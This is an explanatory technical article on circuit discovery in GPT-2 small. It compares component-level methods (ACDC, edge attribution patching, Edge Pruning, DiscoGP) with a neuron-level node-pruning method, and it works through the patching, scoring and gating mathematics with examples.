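# Neurons that coarse circuit methods keep but the task does not need

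## Circuits, neurons and removal tests

Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a language model that produce one specific behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Most methods keep or drop whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the model's main components, so every neuron inside a retained block counts as part of the circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) also tests the neurons. On a standard name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, its method kept six of the twelve MLP blocks but switched off nearly half of the neurons in them. The remaining circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on 95.8% of test prompts.

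### A transformer layer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most language models since. It turns each token of a prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, so that after layer $l$ the vector at a given token position is

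$$r_l = r_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an experimenter can take out one contribution, put another in its place and leave the other terms alone. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

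Only the attention blocks move information between token positions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each block. A head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found late heads that attend from the end of a sentence back to a name and raise that name's logit.

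An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands its 768-number input to 3,072 hidden values, applies a non-linear function to each value on its own, and projects the result back down to 768 numbers. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as a sum over hidden neurons. In slightly simplified notation:

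$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} h_i(x)\, v_i + b, \qquad h_i(x) = \phi(x \cdot k_i + c_i)$$

Here $k_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, $v_i$ is its output vector, $b$ and $c_i$ are constants, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. All of these are fixed after training, and only the activation $h_i(x)$ varies from prompt to prompt. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines what it then adds.

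A single neuron can therefore scale its fixed vector up or down but cannot change the vector's direction. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) point out in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that this prevents any one neuron from working out which years come after a given start year, because the correct pattern of raised and lowered years has a different shape for each start year. Several neurons added together can approximate the correct pattern.

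### Three things called a neuron

The literature uses "neuron" for three different objects, and Haider and colleagues count them separately.

| Unit | Per layer of GPT-2 small | Whole model | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention coordinate | 768 (64 for each head) | 9,216 | One of the 64 numbers a head produces at a position |
| MLP hidden unit | 3,072 | 36,864 | One activation and the output vector it scales |
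| MLP output coordinate | 768 | 9,216 | Everything the block adds to one coordinate of the residual stream |

The two MLP rows are easy to confuse. The block's output weights form a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns. Each hidden unit corresponds to a row, the vector $v_i$, and each output coordinate corresponds to a column, which has one entry per hidden unit. Removing 80% of the matrix's rows is a different operation from removing 80% of its columns, so the two percentages are not interchangeable.

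The architecture also gives a reason to treat hidden units as distinct units, because the non-linear function acts on each hidden value separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "privileged basis" for these coordinates and notes that the block's output has no such basis, since it is a plain linear combination. In its experiments on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. The toolkit described in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) scores the output coordinates by default and offers the hidden units as an option, so two "neuron-level" results may concern different objects. From here on, "neuron" without a qualifier means a hidden unit.

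### Patching, with one sentence

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. Researchers usually represent it as a graph, with the parts as nodes and the routes by which one part's output reaches another as edges. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the term first meant connections between human-interpretable features, and that later work extended it to connections between the outputs of components such as attention heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats the definition as operational, in that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they divide the model into parts, select among them and measure success.

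To test whether a subset is enough, an experimenter ablates the other parts, which means setting each part's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. Haider and colleagues use the last method, called patching.

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes one word, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the correct continuation becomes "John". The two prompts have the same length and opening clause.

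To patch a part, the experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean prompt, but replaces the chosen part's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the replaced value. Finally, the experimenter compares the logits for "Mary" and "John" with those from an unpatched clean run. If the logit for "Mary" falls relative to the logit for "John", the part was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts.

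Suppose the part is a single neuron whose activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. Patching it changes the block's output by $-1.5\,v_i$ and leaves the block's other 3,071 neurons unchanged. Patching the whole MLP block replaces all 3,072 activations at once. If a neuron has activation 2.0 on both prompts, patching it alone changes nothing, however large its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique traces the difference between two prompts and misses what they share. A neuron that helps establish that some name should come next could be equally active on both versions of the Mary and John sentence, in which case patching between them would not reveal it.

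Hanna and colleagues already knew that the MLP block in layer 10 of GPT-2 small mattered for comparing years, so they patched each of its 3,072 neurons in turn. Patching most of them had almost no effect on the output. This was early but limited evidence that an important block can contain mostly unimportant neurons. They patched only each neuron's direct contribution to the logits, leaving out its effect on later layers. They also patched one neuron at a time, which does not establish that all the weak ones can be removed together.

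### The three tasks and their scores

Haider and colleagues evaluate circuits on three tasks that earlier work had made standard.

- Indirect object identification is the Mary and John task. The model should give the person who receives the object a higher logit than the person who gives it.
- Gendered pronouns uses prompts such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", where "he" should get a higher logit than "she". It measures an association between names and pronouns that the model picked up in training.
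- Greater-than uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", where the probability should fall on 44 to 99. Hanna and colleagues, who designed the task, corrupt it by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, after which almost any ending is a valid one.

All three tasks have templated prompts and short, predictable answers. This makes corrupted prompts easy to write, but it also makes the tasks very different from ordinary text.

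The simplest score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on indirect objects. On a prompt with that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the score is above zero, and GPT-2 small reached 99.3%. Accuracy ignores how far the score is above zero, so a circuit could lower the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.1 on every prompt and still have 100% accuracy.

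The greater-than task has many right answers, so its score is a difference between probabilities. Haider and colleagues take the total probability of years more than ten after the start year and subtract the total for years more than ten before it. They say the ten-year margin guards against circuits that always output a high number such as 99. It does not seem to, because a circuit that always output 99 would get the maximum score for every start year up to 88. Hanna and colleagues have a second measure that does detect such circuits, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it.

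KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. With $P_m$ for the full model's probabilities and $P_c$ for the circuit's,

$$D_{KL}(P_m \,\|\, P_c) = \sum_{t} P_m(t) \log \frac{P_m(t)}{P_c(t)}$$

summed over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It would expose the circuit that always answers 99, since the full model spreads its probability over many years. It also covers something the logit difference leaves out on the name task. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, so about half of the probability lies on other tokens, and a circuit could rearrange most of that without any change in the gap between "Mary" and "John".

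### Removing the rest and removing the circuit

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. The experimenter leaves the circuit's activations clean, ablates everything else and reads off one of the scores above. KL divergence can serve directly, with lower values being better. For a score such as logit difference, Seth and colleagues rescale the result:

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

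A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the clean prompt, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt. The choice of baseline affects the value considerably. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task had a logit difference of 3.10 against the model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of full performance, using a baseline of zero. The same 3.10 would be 94% if the baseline were a corrupted run with a logit difference of −3.56.

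A circuit's necessity is how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed and the rest of the model is left intact. (Arora and colleagues call this "completeness", a word Wang and colleagues use for a stricter condition.) Measuring it takes a separate experiment from testing whether the circuit works on its own. Hanna and colleagues ran both experiments on the greater-than task, where the score was the probability of later years minus the probability of all others. The full model scored 81.7%. It scored 72.7% with corrupted inputs everywhere outside the circuit, and −36.6% with corrupted inputs inside the circuit and clean ones outside. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in five Pythia models. The circuits alone kept 89.5% to 93.8% of the model's accuracy on average, and removing only the circuits left an accuracy of at most 0.89%.

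The two tests can agree, but showing that the rest of a model can be removed does not show that the remaining part is needed. If a model has two copies of the same mechanism, either of which can produce the answer, then one copy alone is perfectly faithful. That copy is still not necessary, because removing it leaves the other copy to produce the answer. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over.

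A circuit can pass both tests while containing thousands of parts that do nothing for the task. The full model, for example, is a perfectly faithful circuit, and removing it destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem for attention heads by adding a requirement they call minimality. For each of the 26 heads in their circuit, they looked for a setting in which removing it made a difference, and each removal had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. They did not extend the check to MLP neurons, and their circuit experiments kept every MLP block, with 36,864 neurons in total. In a side experiment, knocking out any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those blocks together made the model fail the task. The blocks evidently matter, but this kind of experiment cannot show how many of their neurons do.

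Haider and colleagues' result belongs with the faithfulness tests. They removed neurons and found that the rest of the model could still do the task with corrupted values in their place. This does not show that every neuron they kept is needed. It also does not show that the removed neurons were inactive in the original model, since a neuron with a working substitute can also be removed with little effect on performance.

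## How coarse methods score a component and keep all its neurons

Haider and colleagues compared their circuits with those from edge attribution patching, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. These three methods came after ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that automated the patching experiments researchers had been running by hand. The four methods choose what to keep in different ways, but each searches a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

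### Edges between components

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the input to any component is the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the start) plus the outputs of all earlier components. An edge $u \to v$ is the term that component $u$ contributes to the sum that component $v$ reads. To remove the edge, an experimenter replaces that one term with its value from the corrupted prompt:

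$$x_v = \sum_{u\ \text{kept}} z_u + \sum_{u\ \text{removed}} z'_u$$

Here $x_v$ is the input to $v$, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Other components that read from $u$ still receive $z_u$. Removing an edge is therefore a narrower intervention than patching the whole component, which changes what every later component reads.

A head reads the residual stream three times, to compute its queries, keys and values. Queries and keys set the attention weights, and values hold the information that the head moves. Researchers usually count the three reads as separate inputs, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. The MLP block in the sixth layer has 78 incoming edges and 223 outgoing ones. Each outgoing edge carries the block's full output, to which all 3,072 neurons contribute.

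### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. The user supplies a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts with corrupted versions, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, removes the edge, reruns the model and checks whether

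$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the graph as it stood before this test and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge. If the increase in KL divergence is below the threshold, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise ACDC puts it back.

Suppose the divergence is 0.020 before ACDC tests an edge and 0.023 after, with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.01. The increase is smaller than $\tau$, so ACDC drops the edge and starts the next test from 0.023. Many small increases can therefore add up to much more than $\tau$. The result can also depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues report one task where it did.

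ACDC can find circuits with very few edges. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the graph Conmy and colleagues use for GPT-2 small consists of attention heads and MLP blocks. Testing an edge from an MLP block in this graph replaces the block's entire output to one downstream component, so ACDC never scores individual neurons. Conmy and colleagues leave the granularity to the user and mention individual neurons as one option.

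### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a new forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those passes with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes the same pairs of prompts and an output measure $L$, such as the logit difference. The score of an edge is

$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

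The first factor is the change that patching would make to the term. The second is the gradient, the rate at which $L$ changes with each number in the input to $v$, measured on the clean prompt. Their product estimates the effect of patching to first order, by multiplying the slope at the starting point by the distance moved.

One forward pass on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. EAP needs only one gradient for each input $x_v$, however many edges lead into it, because $x_v$ is a sum, so a small change to any term has the same effect as the same change to any other. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average over many prompt pairs and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages, where the user chooses $k$.

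The estimate can be poor if the slope changes between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference rises one-for-one with that number up to 1 and is flat beyond it. Patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 1, but EAP uses the slope at 3, which is zero, so it gives the edge a score of zero.

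KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. On the clean prompt, the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so all the gradients are zero. EAP therefore needs a task-specific measure.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with both problems by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts. They call the result EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

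$$S_{IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e - e')\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $n$ is the number of steps, which they set to five. In the example above, if the number on the edge changes linearly with the blend, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. This is much closer to the true effect of −1, and more steps would bring it closer. KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is generally not zero on the blended inputs.

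Hanna and colleagues select edges with a greedy search over the absolute scores, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. They aim for circuits that keep 1% to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They then delete any node with no incoming or no outgoing edges, and repeat until no such node remains. This can remove a whole MLP block, but neither the scoring nor the deletion operates on individual neurons.

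### Learned masks on edges

Both ACDC and EAP judge edges one at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, object that this misses how edges interact, and their method optimises all of them together. Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights fixed and gives each edge a mask $\mu_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which blends the clean and corrupted values:

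$$x_v = \sum_u \left[\mu_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - \mu_{uv})\, z'_u\right]$$

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, while a second term in the loss pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at a cut-off such as 0.5, and the edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that multiplies all of its outgoing edges. Setting an MLP block's mask to zero removes the whole block, but individual neurons have no masks. The sparsity term applies only to the edge masks, so training does not separately reward removing blocks.

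DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, also learns masks on edges between heads and MLP blocks. In its standard form a removed edge contributes zero instead of a corrupted value. The loss has three terms:

- The fidelity term is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer a high probability.
- The completeness term is low when the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.
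- The sparsity term is low when few masks are open.

During training, DiscoGP adds random noise to each mask's score and rounds the result to 0 or 1, but computes the gradient as if it had not rounded. It keeps the edges whose masks end at 1. It also masks individual weights, which makes it the only one of these methods that can remove part of an MLP block.

### Why MLP blocks survive

A method that selects edges removes an MLP block only when the block has lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. Haider and colleagues used a similar rule to compare methods, counting a block as removed only if it had become an "island" in the graph. As long as one useful path through the block remains, the block stays in the circuit with all 3,072 of its neurons.

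This makes blocks hard to remove even when a circuit has very few edges. If a method kept 2% of the edges at random, the MLP block in the sixth layer would still have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge about 78% of the time.

The number of edges cannot be the whole explanation, though. An attention head in the same layer has 422 edges and the block has 301, yet in Haider and colleagues' tests EAP and Edge Pruning dropped many heads and no MLP blocks. Part of the difference may come from a stricter counting rule for heads, which counted a head as kept only if its value input survived. Another likely reason is that an MLP block combines far more computation than a head does. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but only 12 MLP blocks, and nearly every block probably computes something that a later component uses.

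Keeping the block may well be correct, since a side experiment by Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small failed the name task without its later MLP blocks. But none of these edge selections tested the neurons inside a retained block.

### DiscoGP's weight masks

DiscoGP can mask each of a neuron's 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights individually, but it has no single mask for the whole neuron. Yu and colleagues describe this as neuron-level granularity. It is finer than the granularity of edge-only methods, but masking some of a neuron's weights does not remove the neuron.

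Haider and colleagues point out that a neuron remains active unless the method prunes all of its incoming weights. (Masking every outgoing weight would also stop it from affecting the output.) A neuron with 10 of its 768 incoming weights left still has an activation and can add to the block's output. It may also respond to different inputs than in the original model, because it receives only part of the residual stream.

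Even extreme weight sparsity can leave almost every neuron in place. On the indirect-object task, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights. If these were spread at random, a neuron would keep an average of about 14 of its 768 incoming weights, and the chance of it losing all of them would be about one in a million. Trained masks are not random, but the sparsity term is an average over all weight masks, so removing a neuron's last remaining weight lowers it by the same amount as removing any other weight.

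The same thing happens one level up, with the graph's nodes. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the DiscoGP paper, tested weight masks without edge masks on the indirect-object task. The method kept 1.87% of the weights, but 93.6% of the nodes still had at least one of them.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses DiscoGP with only its edge masks, dropping the weight masks partly to stay closer to ACDC. In this form, DiscoGP selects edges without testing anything inside an MLP block.

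### A block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores

A block's score does depend on its neurons, but only through their total. Patching the block changes its output by $\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)\,v_i$, where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are a neuron's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts and $v_i$ is its output vector. Writing $g$ for the gradient $\partial L / \partial x_v$, the EAP score of an edge from the block becomes

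$$S = g^\top \sum_{i=1}^{3072} (h'_i - h_i)\, v_i = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} s_i, \qquad s_i = (h'_i - h_i)\,(g^\top v_i)$$

Each $s_i$ is the first-order score of one neuron along that edge. It is the change in the neuron's activation multiplied by the effect on $L$ of one extra unit of activation. If patching changes a neuron's activation by −1.5 and $g^\top v_i$ is 0.8, its score is $-1.5 \times 0.8 = -1.2$. The block's score is the sum of 3,072 such numbers, and infinitely many combinations give the same sum. (The sum also runs over token positions, unless the graph has a separate node for each position.)

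The result also holds for EAP-IG, which replaces $g$ with an average of several gradients, so the score is still a sum over neurons. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older head-pruning method to give one first-order score to the output of a whole MLP block, and that score is a sum over neurons for the same reason.

Edge Pruning uses the sum as well, in a less obvious way. Differentiating its blended input with respect to a mask gives

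$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_{uv}} = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

which is the EAP score with its sign reversed, computed with the other masks at their current settings. Each training step therefore adjusts the mask according to the neurons' total. The gradient changes as other masks open and close, so Edge Pruning can account for interactions between components that EAP misses. It still cannot distinguish one neuron in a block from another.

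The sum is not exact for ACDC, which measures the real effect of patching. Later layers respond non-linearly, so the effect of replacing all of a block's activations together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. But ACDC also produces a single number for the joint replacement, so it can't be used to tell how the effect is divided among the neurons.

### An eight-neuron example

This invented example uses an MLP block with eight neurons and one edge to a later component. The output measure is the logit difference, and for simplicity the neurons' effects add exactly. The table gives each neuron's score $s_i$ in three versions of the block. A negative score means patching the neuron lowers the logit difference.

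| Neuron | Concentrated | Even | Cancelling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.25 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.25 | +2.0 |
| 3 to 8, each | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| **Whole block** | **−2.0** | **−2.0** | **0** |

The concentrated and even blocks both score −2.0, so EAP ranks them equally and keeps or drops both. If it keeps both, an experimenter could patch neurons 3 to 8 in the concentrated block without changing the logit difference. Patching the same six neurons in the even block would lower the difference by 1.5, three quarters of the block's whole effect. The block score therefore does not show whether any of a block's neurons can be removed.

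In the cancelling block, neuron 1 supports the right answer and neuron 2 opposes it by the same amount, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and drops it. Dropping the edge does not harm faithfulness on this measure, because patching all eight neurons together leaves the logit difference unchanged. But patching neuron 1 alone would lower the logit difference by 2.0, and patching neuron 2 alone would raise it by 2.0. A researcher who took the circuit as a list of everything that affects the answer would miss both neurons.

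Syed and colleagues take absolute values only after adding the neurons' effects together, so opposing effects still cancel. Summing the absolute value of each neuron's score would give the cancelling block 4.0 instead of zero. The concentrated and even blocks would still tie at 2.0 each, so telling them apart requires the individual scores.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges from the heads that copy the right name to the output, and mostly positive scores for edges from a group of heads that work against the right name. EAP can show this opposition because it treats each head as a separate node. If two neurons in the same MLP block opposed each other, EAP would add their effects together.

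Complete cancellation is probably rare in a real block, which usually has many outgoing edges. Each reader has its own gradient $g$, so two neurons that cancel for one reader will generally not cancel for another, unless their changes to the block's output are equal and opposite. The last MLP block is an exception, since its only outgoing edge leads to the logits. For most blocks, the more likely error is to keep the block and include neurons that contribute nothing in the circuit.

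### Why these methods stop at components

The separate terms $s_i$ are easy to compute because the backward pass that EAP already runs supplies the gradients. The toolkit from Seth and colleagues can compute EAP and EAP-IG scores for individual neurons, but it offers ACDC only for whole components, because ACDC decides which edges between components to keep. The difficulty comes when a method still works with edges but tries to make both ends of each edge smaller.

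Since almost any component can read from any earlier one, the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Yu and colleagues say this growth is why earlier methods had not reached the neuron level, and Haider and colleagues make the same argument. In a single MLP block of GPT-2 small, the 3,072 hidden units and 768 output coordinates have $3{,}072 \times 768$, or about 2.4 million, connections between them, roughly 73 times the number of edges in the entire component graph.

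There are far more edges between neurons in different layers. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of MLP blocks, and each pair has $3{,}072^2$ possible edges from a hidden neuron in the earlier block to one in the later block. The total is about 623 million edges, not counting attention heads.

At an assumed 100 forward passes per second, ACDC would need about five and a half minutes to test the 32,491 edges between components and about 72 days to test the 623 million edges between neurons. Edge Pruning would need a trainable mask for each of the neuron-level edges, about five times as many masks as GPT-2 small has parameters. It also needs more memory than ordinary pruning because each component receives its own blend of clean and corrupted values, so the method has to store earlier outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues scaled it to CodeLlama-13B,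 which has 3.88 million edges between components, by spreading the training over several GPUs.

Combining methods saves some of this computation. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching to narrow the graph and then runs edge pruning on what remains, which makes the search 46% faster than the baseline algorithms. Going from components to neurons multiplies the number of edges in GPT-2 small by about 19,000.

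The square law applies to edges, not neurons. Giving every hidden neuron in GPT-2 small its own score or mask takes only 36,864 numbers, slightly more than the number of edges in the component graph. Haider and colleagues took this approach, masking nodes instead of edges. They acknowledge that the masks show which neurons remain in the circuit, but not which of them pass information to which others.

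## How learned masks test components and neurons together

Haider and colleagues put a mask on every attention block, attention head, MLP block and neuron, and train all the masks in a single run while the model's weights stay fixed. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and the parts with a 1 make up the circuit. The method can drop a whole MLP block in one layer and keep the block in another layer but drop half its neurons.

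### Blending the clean and corrupted runs

The method runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts side by side, one layer at a time. The corrupted run is an ordinary forward pass. In the clean run, each masked part passes on a blend of its two activations:

$$\tilde{h} = m\,h + (1-m)\,h'$$

Here $h$ is the part's activation in the clean run, $h'$ is its activation in the corrupted run, and $m$ is its mask. A mask of 1 keeps $h$, and a mask of 0 fully replaces it with $h'$. Earlier layers may already have been patched, so $h$ can differ from the part's activation in the unmodified model. A third run, using the unmodified model on the clean prompt, provides the output that the circuit should reproduce.

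Edge Pruning uses the same blend but applies it separately to each edge, whereas with a mask on a part of the model, every later component receives the same blended value.

GPT-2 small needs 4,622 masks per layer:

| Part | Masks per layer | Whole model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention block | 1 | 12 |
| Attention head | 12 | 144 |
| Attention coordinate | 768 | 9,216 |
| MLP block | 1 | 12 |
| MLP hidden unit | 3,072 | 36,864 |
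| MLP output coordinate | 768 | 9,216 |
| **Total** | **4,622** | **55,464** |

Haider and colleagues report 55,465 trained parameters, one more than this count and about 0.04% of the model's 124.5 million. The count also implies that each part has a single mask for all prompts and token positions. If a neuron matters only at the second name, the method has to keep it at every position.

### How the masks inside a block combine

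A hidden neuron in an MLP block sits behind three masks: its own, the masks on the output coordinates it writes to, and the mask on the whole block. Applying the blend at each stage in turn gives, for output coordinate $j$,

$$\tilde{y}_j = y'_j + M\,o_j \sum_{i=1}^{3072} m_i\,(h_i - h'_i)\,v_{ij}$$

where $y'_j$ is the coordinate's value in the corrupted run, $M$ is the block's mask, $o_j$ is the output coordinate's mask, $m_i$ is the neuron's mask and $v_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the neuron's output vector. The block starts from its corrupted output, and each neuron adds back its own share of the difference between the two prompts. Because the masks multiply, setting $M$ to zero removes every neuron's share, whatever the neurons' own masks are.

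The formula also shows what training can detect that the coarse methods cannot. Suppose $M$ and all the $o_j$ are 1, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. The gradient for one neuron's mask is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = (h_i - h'_i)\,(g^\top v_i)$$

This is the neuron's first-order attribution score with its sign reversed. EAP and Edge Pruning use only the total of these terms, but in node pruning each term adjusts its own neuron's mask, so the method can keep one neuron and drop its neighbour. The block's mask still receives a total, but each term is now weighted by its neuron's mask.

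In the invented block where two neurons cancelled each other out, the block's mask would get no signal about the logit difference, but the masks of the two neurons would get strong signals in opposite directions.

### Working one gate through

Penalising the number of masks above zero gives no useful gradient for training if each mask is an ordinary number between 0 and 1, because the count stays the same as a mask moves from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes only when the mask reaches zero. Penalising the masks' size instead would give a gradient, but many masks could settle at values like 0.3, which would leave it unclear whether those parts belong to the circuit.

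Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this problem for network compression by making each mask random. Their Hard Concrete gate has one trainable parameter, $\log\alpha$, which controls how likely the mask is to be large. On each training step the gate draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad m = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\bigr)$$

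where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Haider and colleagues set $\beta = 0.66$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. The first step gives a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1, which is how the mask can be exactly 0 or exactly 1.

Take a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ on a neuron whose activation is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted one. Three possible draws give:

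| Draw $u$ | $s$ | After stretching | Mask $m$ | Neuron passes on |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | −0.059 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.351 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.965 | 1.059 | 1 | 2.00 |

Over many draws, this gate is exactly 0 about 17% of the time, exactly 1 another 17%, and in between otherwise. Raising $\log\alpha$ to 3 makes it exactly 1 on about 80% of draws and exactly 0 on only 1%. At −3, the two percentages swap.

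For a fixed $u$, the mask changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$ unless it is clipped, so gradient descent can adjust $\log\alpha$. A clipped draw contributes no gradient through the mask, but unclipped draws of the same gate do.

The algorithm draws new masks for each batch, so each training step tests a different random circuit. A neuron's mask receives its gradient while many other neurons are also fully or partly patched, whereas Hanna and colleagues patch neurons one at a time. If two neurons can substitute for each other, training may therefore reveal that at least one must be kept.

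### Turning gates into a circuit

The probability that a gate is open, meaning that its mask is above zero, has a simple formula:

$$P(m > 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) \approx \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.58)$$

It equals one half at $\log\alpha \approx -1.58$, which Haider and colleagues use as the cut-off. Parts with a higher $\log\alpha$ get a final mask of 1, and parts with a lower one get 0.

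During training, a gate exactly at the cut-off is closed on half of the draws and fully open on only about 4%, and its average mask is about 0.2. If the gate finishes just above the cut-off, the final circuit sets its mask to 1, so the part passes on its full clean activation even though it usually passed on much less during training. Scores measured on the random circuits during training therefore cannot replace scores measured after rounding. The effect of rounding depends on how many gates finish near the cut-off.

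Other methods that use the same gate round it differently. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise but allow intermediate values, so with these constants a gate at −1.58 would have a mask of about 0.1, and the mask would reach 0 only below about −2.4. Intermediate values suit compression, where a weakened neuron is harmless, but a circuit has to either include or exclude each part. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the masks at the end of Edge Pruning, then search for the threshold at which the share of masks rounded to 1 equals that average. Their thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

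A neuron belongs to the final circuit only if its own gate and its block's gate are both open, so dropping a block drops all its neurons. Dropping an attention head drops its 64 coordinates. Any figure for neurons removed across the whole model includes those in dropped blocks, even though the block's mask alone was enough to remove them.

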